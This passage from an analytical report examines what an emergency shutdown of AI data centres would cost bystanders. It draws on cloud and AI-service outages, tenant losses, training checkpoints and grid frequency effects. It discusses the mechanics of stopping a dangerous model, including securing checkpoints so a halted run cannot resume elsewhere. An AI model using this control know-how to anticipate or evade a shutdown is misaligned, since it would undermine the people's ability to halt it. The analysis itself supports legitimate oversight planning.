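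A power cut can disrupt even customers whose computing is done elsewhere. In June 2026, a fire at another company's data centre in Delhi forced an emergency shutdown of networking equipment that Google used there. The site did no computing for Google's cloud customers, but customers around Delhi, Mumbai and Chennai had intermittently slow connections for more than two weeks because their traffic had to take other routes.

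### Drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf regions

The Gulf outage is the only one of the six in which an outside authority switched off a data centre. On 1 March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, objects struck an AWS data centre in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* quotes AWS as saying that the fire department cut off the mains power and the generators. AWS had to wait for permission to turn the power back on.

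The firefighters had in effect carried out a full emergency shutdown of one site. At that point, according to an AWS update quoted by Baxtel, the region's other two zones were "functioning normally", although some customers were getting errors when they tried to change their network settings.

The next morning AWS announced that a second zone had lost power. According to the company's update, reproduced in MEED's *Amazon data centre hit highlights sector vulnerabilities*, nobody could start a new machine anywhere in the region, and two widely used storage and database services had high error rates. Machines already running in the third zone were supposed to continue. A region built to survive the loss of one zone may run tolerably well without it but fail badly when it loses another, so if officials close two zones, the second closure could do far more damage than the first.

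AWS confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). 404 Media reported that about 60 AWS services were down in the region.

Residents soon noticed the outages. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, lists three large banks, the payment companies Hubpay and Alaan, and the taxi and food delivery app Careem among the businesses affected. The link to AWS is least certain for the banks. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* reported at the time that it was unclear whether damage to AWS had caused their problems, which the banks described as intermittent. Christian, writing six weeks later, treats the connection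 as established but cites no statement from the banks.

Christian also describes customers who could have moved their work but were not allowed to. Government agencies, hospitals and financial firms in the region often have to keep their data inside the country, so they could not follow AWS's recommendation to restore their systems in Europe. An order to close a region could leave the same kinds of customers unable to move their work, unless regulators suspended the rules first.

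AWS initially expected recovery to take at least a day. On 30 April it still listed 37 UAE services as disrupted and said repairs would take several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). By then the Bahrain region was in a worse state. Tom's Hardware reported that drones had hit it again a few weeks after the first strikes, and that another strike in early April had disabled several zones.

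On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE, according to Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026). Customers who had stored their only copy of any data in the Bahrain region or the worst-hit UAE zone could not recover it. Most customers had restored their services in other regions from backups or by copying data they could still reach, according to AWS's statement in Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026).

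The recovery took months because of fire, water and repeated attacks, so its length is a poor guide to the effects of an ordinary power cut. An official who switched off an undamaged region could switch it back on with its data still there. The first day is better evidence for a short shutdown, while the later months are mainly useful for predicting the effects of a very long one. In that case, most customers would eventually rebuild elsewhere, but those without backups, or without legal permission to move, would be unable to.

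### A quiet outage at Abilene and a loud one at TikTok

Much less is public about the outage at the Stargate campus in Abilene, which only OpenAI is known to use. Neither Oracle nor OpenAI seems to have published an incident report, so the story comes from journalists investigating why OpenAI had dropped plans to expand there. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* describes a winter outage of several days that took "several buildings" offline by disrupting the liquid-cooling equipment the chips need to run.

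Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* gives a slightly different account, based on reporting by The Information. It describes faults in the power equipment as well as the cooling, and says the site went offline "for days at a time", which suggests more than one outage.

The phrase "several buildings" is puzzling because Epoch AI estimates that only one building was fully working until 24 December 2025, and only two from then until May. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* also describes Abilene as a two-building campus at the time. "Several" may have meant two, or it may have included buildings without working chips, since the third building appeared to have all its cooling equipment by mid-January.

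None of these three articles mentions a loss of service to OpenAI's customers. That is weak evidence that there was none, since all three were mainly about construction and none gives the dates of the outage. The writers might not have connected a slight slowdown in ChatGPT lasting an afternoon with Abilene.

Even if customers noticed nothing, the likeliest reason is that OpenAI had plenty of capacity elsewhere. Assuming both buildings were working and both stopped, the reach of the outage was:

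255,000 H100e at Abilene ÷ 1,743,000 H100e in total = about 15%

The total is Epoch AI's median estimate of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. Across the estimate's 90% range, Abilene's share would be between 12% and 20%. If the outage came before the second building was ready, the central estimate of its share would fall to about 7%.

OpenAI was using roughly half its capacity for research and development, so it could have made up for the whole loss by pausing less than a third of that work, and kept every paying customer online. Nobody has reported that it did so, but the possibility means that outsiders can learn little from an outage with no reported disruption. The site may be harmless to switch off, or its owner may only have had spare machines. A repeat might also be more disruptive, because all eight buildings are now running and a failure of the whole campus would stop four times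 as much capacity.

The lack of reported harm to banks or shops is also unsurprising, since none is known to have used the site. Abilene mostly confirms what the list of users already suggested about collateral damage.

Another outage began over the weekend of 24 and 25 January 2026, when a storm cut power to an Oracle data centre and disrupted TikTok, according to an Oracle statement in The Star's *Oracle says data center outage causing issues faced by US TikTok users* (2026). More than 200 million Americans use the app, according to Arab News' *Oracle says data center outage causing issues faced by US TikTok users* (2026). On Tuesday 27 January, Oracle said the companies were still working to restore the service.

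The fault looked political to many users. TikTok had changed hands days earlier, and some people could not send messages containing the word "Epstein". NPR's tests found that the problem was inconsistent, and TikTok was still investigating the cause (Michigan Public, 2026). California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had already linked TikTok's problems to the suppression of posts critical of President Trump. People could easily suspect political motives behind a sudden shutdown of an AI model too, if the authorities were slow to explain it.

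The Abilene outage was probably less noticeable than TikTok's because OpenAI could move its work more easily. OpenAI could send customers' requests to other sites, while TikTok apparently did not have enough working capacity elsewhere to hide the fault. The two cases do not show that outages at shared sites are more noticeable than those at dedicated ones, because Oracle did not say who else used the second data centre, and TikTok's own machines there had stopped. A campus that served only one popular app could be just as noticeable when it closed.

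### Software faults that spread further than power cuts

The outages described so far all began with a physical fault. The two outages that reached customers furthest from the original fault began in software, and nobody lost power in either.

On the night of 19 October 2025, a fault in AWS's Northern Virginia region made a database service called DynamoDB unreachable. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the problem to the system that maintains DynamoDB's entry in DNS, the internet's address book. Several copies of one program update this entry, in case one fails. One copy was running unusually late and overwrote the current list of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old list because it was out of date, which left the entry blank. The programs could not repair it by themselves.

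DynamoDB's database machines were still working, but new connections could not find them. Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB, including the one that tracks the physical servers that run customers' virtual machines. Virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy throughout, but customers could not start new ones.

Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but the recovery caused further problems. The server-tracking system had to re-establish contact with a huge number of servers at once. It kept falling behind and starting again until engineers limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system. The system that connects new machines to the network then developed a backlog. Automatic health checks classified machines still waiting for a connection as broken, and took working capacity out of service. The last of the main problems ended at 14:20 on 20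 October, about 14½ hours after the first began. For some customers of Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, problems lasted until the following morning.

As in London, restarting took several times longer than fixing the original fault. Estimates of the harm from a shutdown should therefore also include the hours spent restarting after the order is lifted.

The Virginia fault also affected services outside Virginia. For about an hour and a half, some customers could not log in to the AWS management website in other regions. In every region, Redshift customers who used a common type of login could not run queries, because Redshift checked their group membership with a service in Virginia. Callers to call centres that used Amazon Connect also heard busy tones or silence. AWS moved its customer support site to another region, but faulty account data then prevented legitimate customers from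 using it.

This outage is another reason to keep a region's control plane working during a shutdown. Disabling the control plane could leave a dangerous model running while harming ordinary customers in distant regions.

Google's outage of 12 June 2025 spread even more widely. Google Cloud uses a system called Service Control to check that each request complies with its policies and is within the customer's quota. According to the part of Google's incident report that Ventrata, a software company, posted for its own customers, Google added a new check to this system on 29 May. As a precaution, Google introduced the code one region at a time, but this did not reveal the mistake because the faulty part would run only when a certain kind of policy appeared.

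A policy of that kind arrived two weeks later with some blank fields. Google's systems copied it to every region within seconds (quoted in Willison, 2025). In each region, Service Control read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again. Staggering the release of new code is supposed to confine a fault to one place, but it cannot when the data that triggers the fault goes everywhere at once.

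Google recovered by bypassing the faulty check. This restored most regions within two hours, according to the preliminary account reproduced in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*. Recovery took much longer in the Iowa region, where the policy database became overloaded. As with AWS, most work that was already running continued. BTW Media, citing Google's full report, says the main failure did not directly affect existing machines or streaming.

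SiliconANGLE's *Identity and access management failure in Google Cloud* (2025) lists parts of the internet company Cloudflare and Google's own office apps among the affected services. GitLab, a Google Cloud customer that hosts software projects, had spread its systems over three zones. GitLab's *Incident Review* (Kyrala, 2025) reports that all three were equally affected, so there was nowhere to redirect traffic. GitLab's services were down or impaired for almost three hours.

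GitLab's staff also lost several tools they needed to respond. They could not open a support request because the Google website for doing so had failed. Their handbook of emergency procedures was offline, and their performance records had gaps because GitLab kept them in Google's storage. Google's public status page did not acknowledge the outage until an hour after it began. Hospitals and banks might have just as much trouble finding out what was happening during a deliberate shutdown, so an official would need a way to reach them that did not depend on the affected cloud.

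Neither fault involved a dedicated AI campus, but a campus that relies on a cloud's shared login or policy system could lose service in the same way. Ordinary services, such as a bank's, rarely depend on an AI campus, so a separate campus protects them from its closure more reliably than it protects itself from cloud faults.

### How much weight six outages can bear

Six outages are too few to show how often closing a shared site would hurt bystanders, or how badly on average. They are also unrepresentative, because outages at shared sites are easier to notice. When a cloud region fails, people soon find out because their banking apps stop working. Abilene's outage became widely known only after journalists began asking about a cancelled construction project. Other AI campuses may have stopped for days without any outsider noticing, in which case the public record overstates the harm from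 outages at dedicated sites. It may instead understate the harm, if those outages slowed chatbots and nobody traced the problem to a building.

The companies' own records would not fill this gap. AWS publishes a report whenever an outage has a broad and significant effect on its customers, and it lists only 18 since April 2011. Eleven of them concern Northern Virginia or what AWS called its US East region. That is a good reason to be especially careful about closing Northern Virginia, where several frontier models run alongside ordinary business software. But because the list covers only large outages, it contains few of the small, contained failures that an official would want to compare them with.

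The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of sharing, even if the harm in the Gulf was hundreds of times greater. Abilene served one user, provided a modest part of that user's capacity, and ran work that could move or wait. The UAE region served many users, some of whom were legally barred from leaving, and there was a war going on around it.

A single well-documented outage can show that an assumption is unsafe. The London outage showed that losing one zone can affect others, and the Virginia outage showed that the effects can spread beyond the region. These cases justify checking for such connections before a shutdown, but we can't use them to estimate how likely a particular region is to have them.

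None of the six accidents involved switching off only the AI halls in a shared region, which is the option an official would most often want. Google has said it is expanding its regular tests of what happens when a whole cluster of computers loses power. If it ran one of those tests on a cluster of AI chips and published a list of the ordinary services affected, officials would learn more about that option than from any of these accidents.

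## Who loses when the AI service itself stops

Even if a site has no banks, shops or tax offices as tenants, closing it would harm the AI's direct users, companies whose products send requests to the AI, and any other AI developers renting space there.

### Direct users and business customers

ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. About 100 million plans were paid. Kowalski (2026) points out in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paid Plans* that this figure combines consumers and businesses, whereas the 50 million OpenAI reported in February covered only consumers. OpenAI also had over nine million paying business users in February, so it is fairer to compare the 100 million with about 59 million.

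Roughly one ChatGPT user in twelve has a paid plan. Many of the others could probably do without ChatGPT for an afternoon, though some students and sole traders rely on the free version.

Anthropic depends more on companies. About 80% of its revenue comes from businesses, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. By early April more than 1,000 businesses were each spending over $1 million a year with it, twice as many as in February. In April Anthropic also passed OpenAI in number of business customers, according to spending data from the payments company Ramp cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Stopping Claude might interrupt more companies' systems, though stopping ChatGPT would probably inconvenience more people.

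User counts leave out people who depend on a model without knowing it. If an online shop uses Claude to handle returns, its customers wait when the model stops, even if they have never opened an Anthropic account.

### What recent outages looked like

The closest parallel to losing a site's chips is an OpenAI outage that began late on 9 June 2025, Pacific time. OpenAI reported that a routine operating system update had disconnected many of its AI servers from the network. The servers still had power but could not receive requests. At the peak, about 35% of requests failed in ChatGPT and 25% in the API, which other companies' software uses to call OpenAI's models. The worst six hours were from 11:00 to 17:00 in Paris and Berlin, so the outage affected European office workers for most of their day. IsDown's *Outage in OpenAI* (2025) lists the whole incident as lasting a day, with voice mode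 among the last features to recover.

Most requests still got through, even at the worst point. Closing one of several sites would probably have a similar effect, with many users getting an error, trying again and succeeding.

Claude's outage on 29 September 2026 was much shorter but affected the website, the API, Claude Code (the coding tool) and Cowork (Anthropic's agent for office tasks). Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026) puts the first errors at 14:00 UTC. Existing conversations were mostly working again by 14:36, but a second fault stopped many people from signing in, starting a chat or opening a coding session. Anthropic advised signed-in users not to sign out. Most services had recovered by 14:59, though some messages sent during that hour may have been lost.

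OpenAI had a longer but apparently milder disruption on 25 November 2026. IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026) recorded 4 hours and 24 minutes of errors in ChatGPT, the office agent ChatGPT Work and the online version of the coding agent Codex. The most severe rating it gave was that some users were having problems.

A service can also fail while its chips are working normally. OpenAI (2025) reports that a fault at an outside network provider made its websites unreliable for about three hours in November 2025 but did not affect its phone apps or API. In July 2026, the loss of one copy of a regional identity database disrupted ChatGPT and Codex, according to ilert's *OpenAI*.

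These interruptions are common. In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) compiled a registry of AI outages from January 2025 to October 2026. It lists 303 disruptions at Anthropic and 175 at OpenAI that affected software developers and lasted between one hour and a day. Anthropic's total 838 hours and average just under three hours each, while OpenAI's total 887 hours and average about five. Each total is at most about 5% of the period. Customers therefore have plenty of practice with short, partial failures but very little with a complete stop lasting a week.

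### What happens to people's work

Wu also measured how outages affect an unusual kind of work, running automated programs that look for price differences on the Ethereum blockchain. The public record shows when a trader releases a new program and every trade it makes. Wu compared about 9,000 traders' accounts on days with and without an outage at OpenAI or Anthropic.

After an eight-hour outage, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program was about a third below normal that day and again two days later. It appeared to rise above normal three days after the outage, perhaps because people were finishing delayed work, though the rise could be chance. Over the four days, about 15% fewer accounts than usual released a program. Programs already running kept making price-difference trades at 99% of their normal rate. These programs react in milliseconds, and a call to an AI model takes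 seconds, so relying on one for each trade would make them too slow.

The blockchain does not show who uses AI tools, so Wu had to infer it from the timing. Forced sales of borrowers' collateral were also less common during outages, for reasons that remain unclear. Even so, the study suggests that when the AI stops, a business can keep running software it used AI to write, but not software that calls the AI for every customer, unless it has prepared a fallback.

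Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared over 8,000 professional developers in Italy and other European countries, and estimated that the Italians' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered.

That estimate should not be used as a forecast, because studies of the same ban disagree about who lost productivity. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later analysis, found that less experienced developers briefly produced more, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. *Beyond Code* (2025) found nearly the opposite. Novices' productivity fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended, while more experienced developers showed no significant change.

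The ban also differed from a shutdown because ChatGPT was still running. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italians' use of tools for getting round internet blocks rose significantly. Those tools would have been useless if the authorities had switched off the model's chips.

For their diary study *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea to work without language models for four days. Some postponed or gave up tasks. Others lowered their standards, such as a student who stopped polishing her English emails to her professor. An English teacher took much longer to prepare materials and had to rearrange her schedule or work late. Two participants asked other people for help and found them more useful than the AI.

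Six of the ten were students, and all had agreed to take part. One said she would have refused in a week with a coding assignment, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. The study probably understates the disruption for people who lose the service without warning just before a deadline. It does show that four days without AI can be annoying but manageable for people who can choose what to put off.

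### Switching to another model

The simplest remedy is to use a competitor. One participant in the diary study already switched between ChatGPT and Grok when she wanted a second opinion. A company can do the same if its software can call several models, but it has to set this up beforehand. Instructions that work well with one model may produce worse answers from another, and a bank may need to approve the new supplier before sending it customers' data.

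A developer may also be able to keep users from noticing the loss by moving their requests to its own spare sites. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), a study of 156 serious incidents, recommends more automatic failover for this reason, though failover helps only if the other sites have enough capacity.

The same limit applies to competitors. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that OpenAI used about 900,000 H100e for inference in 2025. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's frontier division and SpaceXAI together had about 4.4 million H100e for all their work at the end of the year. If OpenAI had stopped and all its customers had moved to those four, serving them would have taken:

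900,000 ÷ 4,400,000 = about 20% of the four developers' capacity

They could probably have freed this capacity by pausing research, but not in the first few minutes, and their shares would have been uneven. If Google DeepMind had also stopped, the other three would have had to serve Gemini's users too, with 2.8 million H100e between them. An order against one model therefore leaves its customers much better off than an order against all frontier AI would.

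If one AI service closed, its customers could overload a competitor's and cause a second outage, because some developers have had little spare capacity even on normal days. In April 2026, Anthropic said that rising consumer use had affected Claude's reliability, especially at peak hours, according to TechInformed. Most status reports in Wu's registry gave no cause for the disruption, but where companies did give one, it was overload in 19% of cases.

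A fallback can also run in the same building as the service it backs up. An office that planned to use Microsoft's Copilot whenever ChatGPT failed might find both services slow if one of their shared Fairwater sites closed.

A company that runs a downloadable model on its own servers could keep working through the closure of every AI campus. Many companies are already considering free models of this kind to save money, and the head of one firm told Axios that some are as good as the paid ones. But the company would need suitable chips and people who have tested the model on its tasks, and a version small enough for a laptop will do less. If the company rents the chips from a cloud, its backup may be in a region the authorities are also closing.

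Doing the work by hand is the last resort, and it gets harder as firms reorganise around AI. A call centre with 50 staff can cope with a day without its chatbot by making callers wait. If the centre has cut its staff to ten because of the chatbot, most callers will give up.

Interruptions are harder to recover from when they stop an agent than when they stop a chatbot. A chatbot's user loses an answer, but an agent that fails halfway through processing a refund may have paid the customer without recording the payment, and someone has to find out which steps it completed. *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that OpenAI had about 10 million users of agents by July 2026. A business can limit the damage by making its agents record every step and by giving staff a way to take over.

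### Hospitals, public services and security work

The most serious losses would be in work that cannot wait. According to TechInformed, Anthropic says that customers in health care, government and finance increasingly need Claude to run in their own region to meet legal requirements, and that some customers use it for critical work. This shows that such organisations buy the service, but not what would happen to a patient or a benefit claim if it stopped.

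Outage reports do not establish who loses service either. When a fault hit 18 parts of OpenAI's service in July 2026, the company initially did not disclose how many customers it affected, where they were or what share of requests failed, according to BTW Media. A hospital could have been among those customers without appearing in the public record.

The harm from an outage depends on what the model is used for. If a hospital uses it to draft discharge letters, doctors can write the letters themselves and patients may go home a few hours late. If the model sorts urgent messages from patients at night, when no nurse is on duty to read them, an hour's outage could be dangerous. The same hospital might do both through one account. Only the hospital can tell an official which of its systems would fail and how quickly staff could take over the work.

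Security teams that rely on a hosted model to examine suspicious activity on their networks would lose it in a shutdown, while attackers running downloaded models on private machines would keep theirs. The attackers would have the most to gain in the first hours, before the security teams had moved their monitoring elsewhere.

An emergency order could exempt users such as hospitals if the danger came from how some people were using the model. If the model itself had become dangerous, leaving it running for hospitals could defeat the order's purpose. Hospitals would then need advance notice or a tested replacement.

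### Other developers on the same campus

A developer that rents space on a campus can lose capacity through no fault of its own. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to use SpaceX’s Colossus 1 supercomputer for inference* (2026) reported that Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limit on Claude Code when it rented Colossus 1. If the authorities closed the site, Anthropic might have to lower its limits.

Closing Colossus 2 because of Grok would also stop Anthropic's roughly 100,000 chips there. If each is worth 2.5 H100s, like the B200 chips at Colossus 1, Anthropic would lose about 250,000 H100e. Adding Anthropic's chips at both Colossus sites to Epoch AI's end-of-2025 estimate of its capacity gives a total of roughly 1.7 million H100e, so the closure would stop about 15% of its capacity. The true share is probably smaller because Anthropic has also been adding chips elsewhere.

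Anthropic could survive the loss of a campus more easily than most AI companies. Claude runs on three families of chips, from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, so Anthropic can move work among several suppliers. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* thought this gave it some protection, but that a shortage would still force it to limit usage, delay new customers or pay more for computing elsewhere. A startup with all its chips on one campus might lose its entire service.

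The tenant may also lose money on capacity it can't use. Anthropic's payments to SpaceX for the two sites come to about $41 million a day. At the average price per chip, the part at Colossus 2 costs about $13 million a day. Whether Anthropic would still owe this during a government-ordered shutdown depends on the contract. A developer choosing a campus therefore has reason to ask how safely its neighbours operate, and what happens to the rent if one of them causes a closure.

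### Stopping training and stopping inference

A training run can usually wait. At intervals, the developer saves a checkpoint, a copy of the unfinished model and the other data needed to continue. After a shutdown, it reloads the latest one:

delay = length of the shutdown + time to restart + work since the last checkpoint

Suppose a training run on 100,000 chips saves a checkpoint every two hours, the campus closes for three days and restarting takes half a day. The developer would finish about three and a half days late and repeat at most two hours of work. At the average price Anthropic pays SpaceX, the idle chips would cost about $44 million. Almost all of the direct loss would fall on the developer or its landlord, while customers would get the next model a few days later.

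A checkpoint cannot make up for interrupted inference, because a caller who hung up when the chatbot went silent may already have gone to another company. The harm also depends on the time of day, unlike the harm from a training delay. A ten-minute outage at three in the morning might go unnoticed, but one during a busy afternoon could interrupt millions of conversations.

An official with a choice should therefore stop training first, if the danger allows it. But training and live service can be hard to separate. On 9 July 2025 a faulty software change hit a control system that OpenAI used mainly for low-priority work. The system was also managing some live inference, according to OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025). One model's API worked poorly for about 20 minutes and ChatGPT's search feature for about 35. Anyone who had switched off that system thinking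 it ran only background jobs would have cut off customers too.

The checkpoint that limits how much work is lost when a training run stops also makes the stop easier to undo, because a developer can copy it to another campus and continue the run there. If the order is meant to end a dangerous run, the authorities have to secure the saved copies as well as the chips.

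## What a sudden shutdown does to the power grid

If an AI campus stops drawing power too suddenly when it shuts down, the disturbance could spread through the electricity grid to nearby homes and hospitals that use neither the AI nor the cloud.

### Why supply and demand have to match

Grids store very little electricity, so power stations must generate almost exactly as much as customers are using at any moment. The frequency of the current, which in North America alternates 60 times a second (60 hertz), reflects this balance. In *New Ride-through Requirements for Large Computational Facilities* (2026), the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of that state's grid, compares the frequency to a heartbeat that all equipment on the grid has to match.

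Many power stations make electricity by spinning heavy generators in step with one another. If a gigawatt of demand vanishes, steam or burning gas keeps driving the turbines just as hard against a smaller load, so they speed up and the frequency rises. How fast it rises at first depends on inertia, which ERCOT's *Inertia* (2018) defines as the resistance of the rotating masses to a change in frequency. Within seconds, automatic controls called governors reduce the generators' output and stop the rise. Operators then bring the frequency back to 60 hertz over a few minutes.

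The voltage rises too, because less power is flowing through the lines. Frequency changes across the whole connected grid, but voltage rises most near the site that stopped. Operators can lower the voltage by disconnecting capacitor banks, which normally keep it from dropping too far on busy lines.

If frequency or voltage rises too far, other equipment may disconnect to protect itself, which can cause a blackout. The danger is greatest when generators have little room to reduce their output. As Power Magazine points out, a generator already running at its minimum cannot go any lower. This is most likely at night, when demand is low, so a shutdown timed to disrupt the fewest chatbot users may come at a bad time for the grid.

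### The effect of losing a campus like Abilene

Engineers use a simple approximation:

frequency change ≈ power lost ÷ frequency response

The frequency response is the number of megawatts of imbalance that it takes to move the frequency by 0.1 hertz. In Texas it averaged 2,127 megawatts in 2025, according to Texas RE's *Appendix A*, an analysis by the organisation that monitors the reliability of the state's grid. The computers at the Stargate campus in Abilene account for about 824 megawatts, which gives:

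824 MW ÷ 2,127 MW per 0.1 Hz ≈ 0.04 Hz

The frequency would therefore settle at about 60.04 hertz. It would briefly go higher, because governors need a few seconds to respond. Texas RE reports that during this first swing it takes an average of 1,043 megawatts to move the frequency by 0.1 hertz, so the peak would be about 60.08 hertz. The cooling equipment would also stop, adding to the lost load, but even if the campus drew a full gigawatt, the peak would be about 60.1 hertz.

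The averages come from only six events, all of them power station failures that lowered the frequency. Generators may respond less strongly when they have to cut output instead of raising it. However, Texas has already lost more demand at once than Abilene's computers use. ERCOT's *FAQ* (2025) describes a December 2022 event in which unusually severe network faults removed 1,398 megawatts of demand in West Texas, as about 180 large electricity users cut their consumption. Even an abrupt shutdown of Abilene alone is therefore unlikely to black out the state.

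### Two accidents in Northern Virginia

The best-documented sudden loss of data-centre demand began at about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, when a lightning-protection device failed on a 230,000-volt line. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces the grid's reliability standards, reconstructs the event in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

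Automatic equipment at both ends of a power line kept trying to reconnect it, which caused six faults in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second, but nearby voltages fell to between 25% and 40% of normal. Data centres using about 1,500 megawatts switched to their backup power, although the electricity company had not disconnected any of them.

A safety feature made the loss much worse. It switched many of the data centres to backup power if they detected three voltage dips within a minute, and they stayed on backup until someone reconnected them by hand. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid and stayed off for hours.

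The frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. The voltage reached 7% above normal, and operators disconnected capacitor banks to lower it. NERC concluded that neither posed a serious risk, but warned that larger losses might.

Northern Virginia is on the Eastern Interconnection, which is much larger than the Texas grid. Based on the average for the first swing, losing 1,500 megawatts of demand in Texas would raise the frequency by about 0.14 hertz, three times as much as in the Eastern Interconnection. An official therefore needs to know which grid a campus is on as well as how much power it uses.

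A larger accident followed on 22 July 2026. According to PJM, the regional grid operator, a mechanical failure took a line out of service in Northern Virginia at 7:56 a.m., and data centres using 2,970 megawatts disconnected. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts of demand to disconnect. PJM puts the total loss at about 3,800 megawatts, slightly less than the sum of those two figures and nearly 4% of the demand it was serving. PJM brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes and reported no significant effects on reliability.

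Deliberately cutting power to one large AI campus could raise the grid voltage enough to make neighbouring data centres, including some that serve ordinary cloud customers, switch to backup power. Those customers should notice nothing if the backup works, but backup power failed at Google's London site in October 2026.

### The largest loss Texas can absorb

ERCOT has studied how much demand its grid could lose at once before the frequency risked becoming unstable. For the original study, its engineers searched past records for the moment when generators had the least room to reduce their output and inertia was moderate. They chose 2:47 a.m. on 12 March 2024, when batteries provided 582 megawatts of that room. They passed over the time with the lowest inertia because it usually coincides with plenty of wind or solar power, which can cut its output quickly. They also assumed that the lost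 demand would not return, as would be true in a shutdown.

ERCOT (2025) used a limit of 2,600 megawatts, based on an assessment by its operations staff. By June 2026, the limit was 3,200 megawatts, according to *PGRR 122 Reliability Performance Criteria for Loss of Load* (Huang, 2026). ERCOT had said it would repeat the analysis with newer conditions and equipment, which may explain the increase. The limit comes from simulations, and the losses ERCOT has described are well below it.

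The computers at OpenAI's Abilene campus use about a quarter of that limit. That campus and the Denton data centre, which OpenAI probably uses, total 1,086 megawatts, about a third of the limit. If Microsoft's new Abilene campus also drew all its power from the grid, the total would rise to 1,758 megawatts, more than half. Shutting down all three at once would still be within the limit but would leave much less room for anything else to go wrong.

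Other sites could add to the loss. ERCOT's *Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads* (2026) identified four groups of large electricity users that could each drop more than 3,200 megawatts of demand after a fault, mainly because their computers are too sensitive to voltage. The assessment assumed that every site was using all the power ERCOT had approved for it. In June, each group was still using less than the limit. ERCOT may restrict how much power a group's members use if the group's demand is likely to exceed the limit.

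### New rules for large electricity users

In September 2025, NERC sent electricity companies and grid operators recommendations on large electricity users (NERC, 2026). The responses showed that most lacked adequate procedures for data centres, so NERC issued a stronger alert on 4 May 2026. According to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026), the reason is that data centres can drop off the grid, or cause large swings in power, within seconds, which leaves operators little time to respond.

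The alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), lists seven actions. Three would help someone planning a shutdown:

- Grid planners should record how fast each site can raise or lower its demand, what generators it has, and whether it does AI training, inference or other work.
- They should study what would happen if several sites dropped off together, including by their operators' choice.
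- Grid operators should set up direct communication with the sites, so that they can give instructions in an emergency.

Companies had to report their progress by 3 August, but NERC cannot fine them for ignoring the advice. On 16 July the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees NERC, ordered it to submit a first set of binding standards by the end of 2026. PJM does not expect ride-through standards, which would require data centres to stay connected through brief disturbances, until 2027.

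Texas moved sooner, and its ride-through rules took effect on 1 August 2026. Covered sites may no longer disconnect while voltage and frequency stay within set ranges. Some older sites are exempt, though ERCOT may ask them to use less power when the grid is under strain. The rules are meant to prevent automatic disconnections during ordinary faults, so they do little to reduce the effect of a shutdown order. But they should make a second wave of disconnections less likely, because neighbouring sites will tolerate larger changes in voltage.

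Under a separate Texas rule, projects must be wired so that no single fault of the kinds planners normally consider can disconnect more than 1,000 megawatts of demand. The rule applies to projects whose developers submitted their connection studies from June 2025 onwards. A campus that draws more than that limit therefore needs its supply divided into parts, which also makes it easier to switch off in stages.

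### More demand behind one switch

A dedicated campus protects cloud customers from a shutdown, but it can make the shutdown harder on the grid. In a shared region, the AI halls may be in several buildings on different substations, so a cloud company could switch them off one at a time and the grid would lose a little demand at each step. Colossus 2 has 1,246 megawatts of computers on one campus. If SpaceX shut it down all at once, the grid could lose nearly as much demand as it did in Virginia in 2024, depending on how much of the site's power came from its own generators.

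A dedicated campus has less of a disadvantage if the alternative is to close an entire cloud region. Switching off all of Google's Columbus cluster, which SemiAnalysis put at more than a gigawatt, would disturb the grid about as much as closing a large campus.

Separating AI from shared cloud regions would make little difference to the grid if an order stopped a model everywhere at once. The same chips would shut down whether they were on campuses or in shared regions, and the effect on each grid would depend on how many of them it powered. The drawback of a dedicated campus is therefore greatest when an official wants to close a single site, which is also when separation most helps the cloud's other customers.

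The problem will grow as campuses get larger. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Wisconsin site to reach 2,263 megawatts by mid-2028, about one and a half times the 2024 loss. For now, the evidence from Texas and Virginia suggests that concern for the grid is a weak reason to delay shutting down one campus, but a good reason to avoid shutting down several on the same grid in the same minute.

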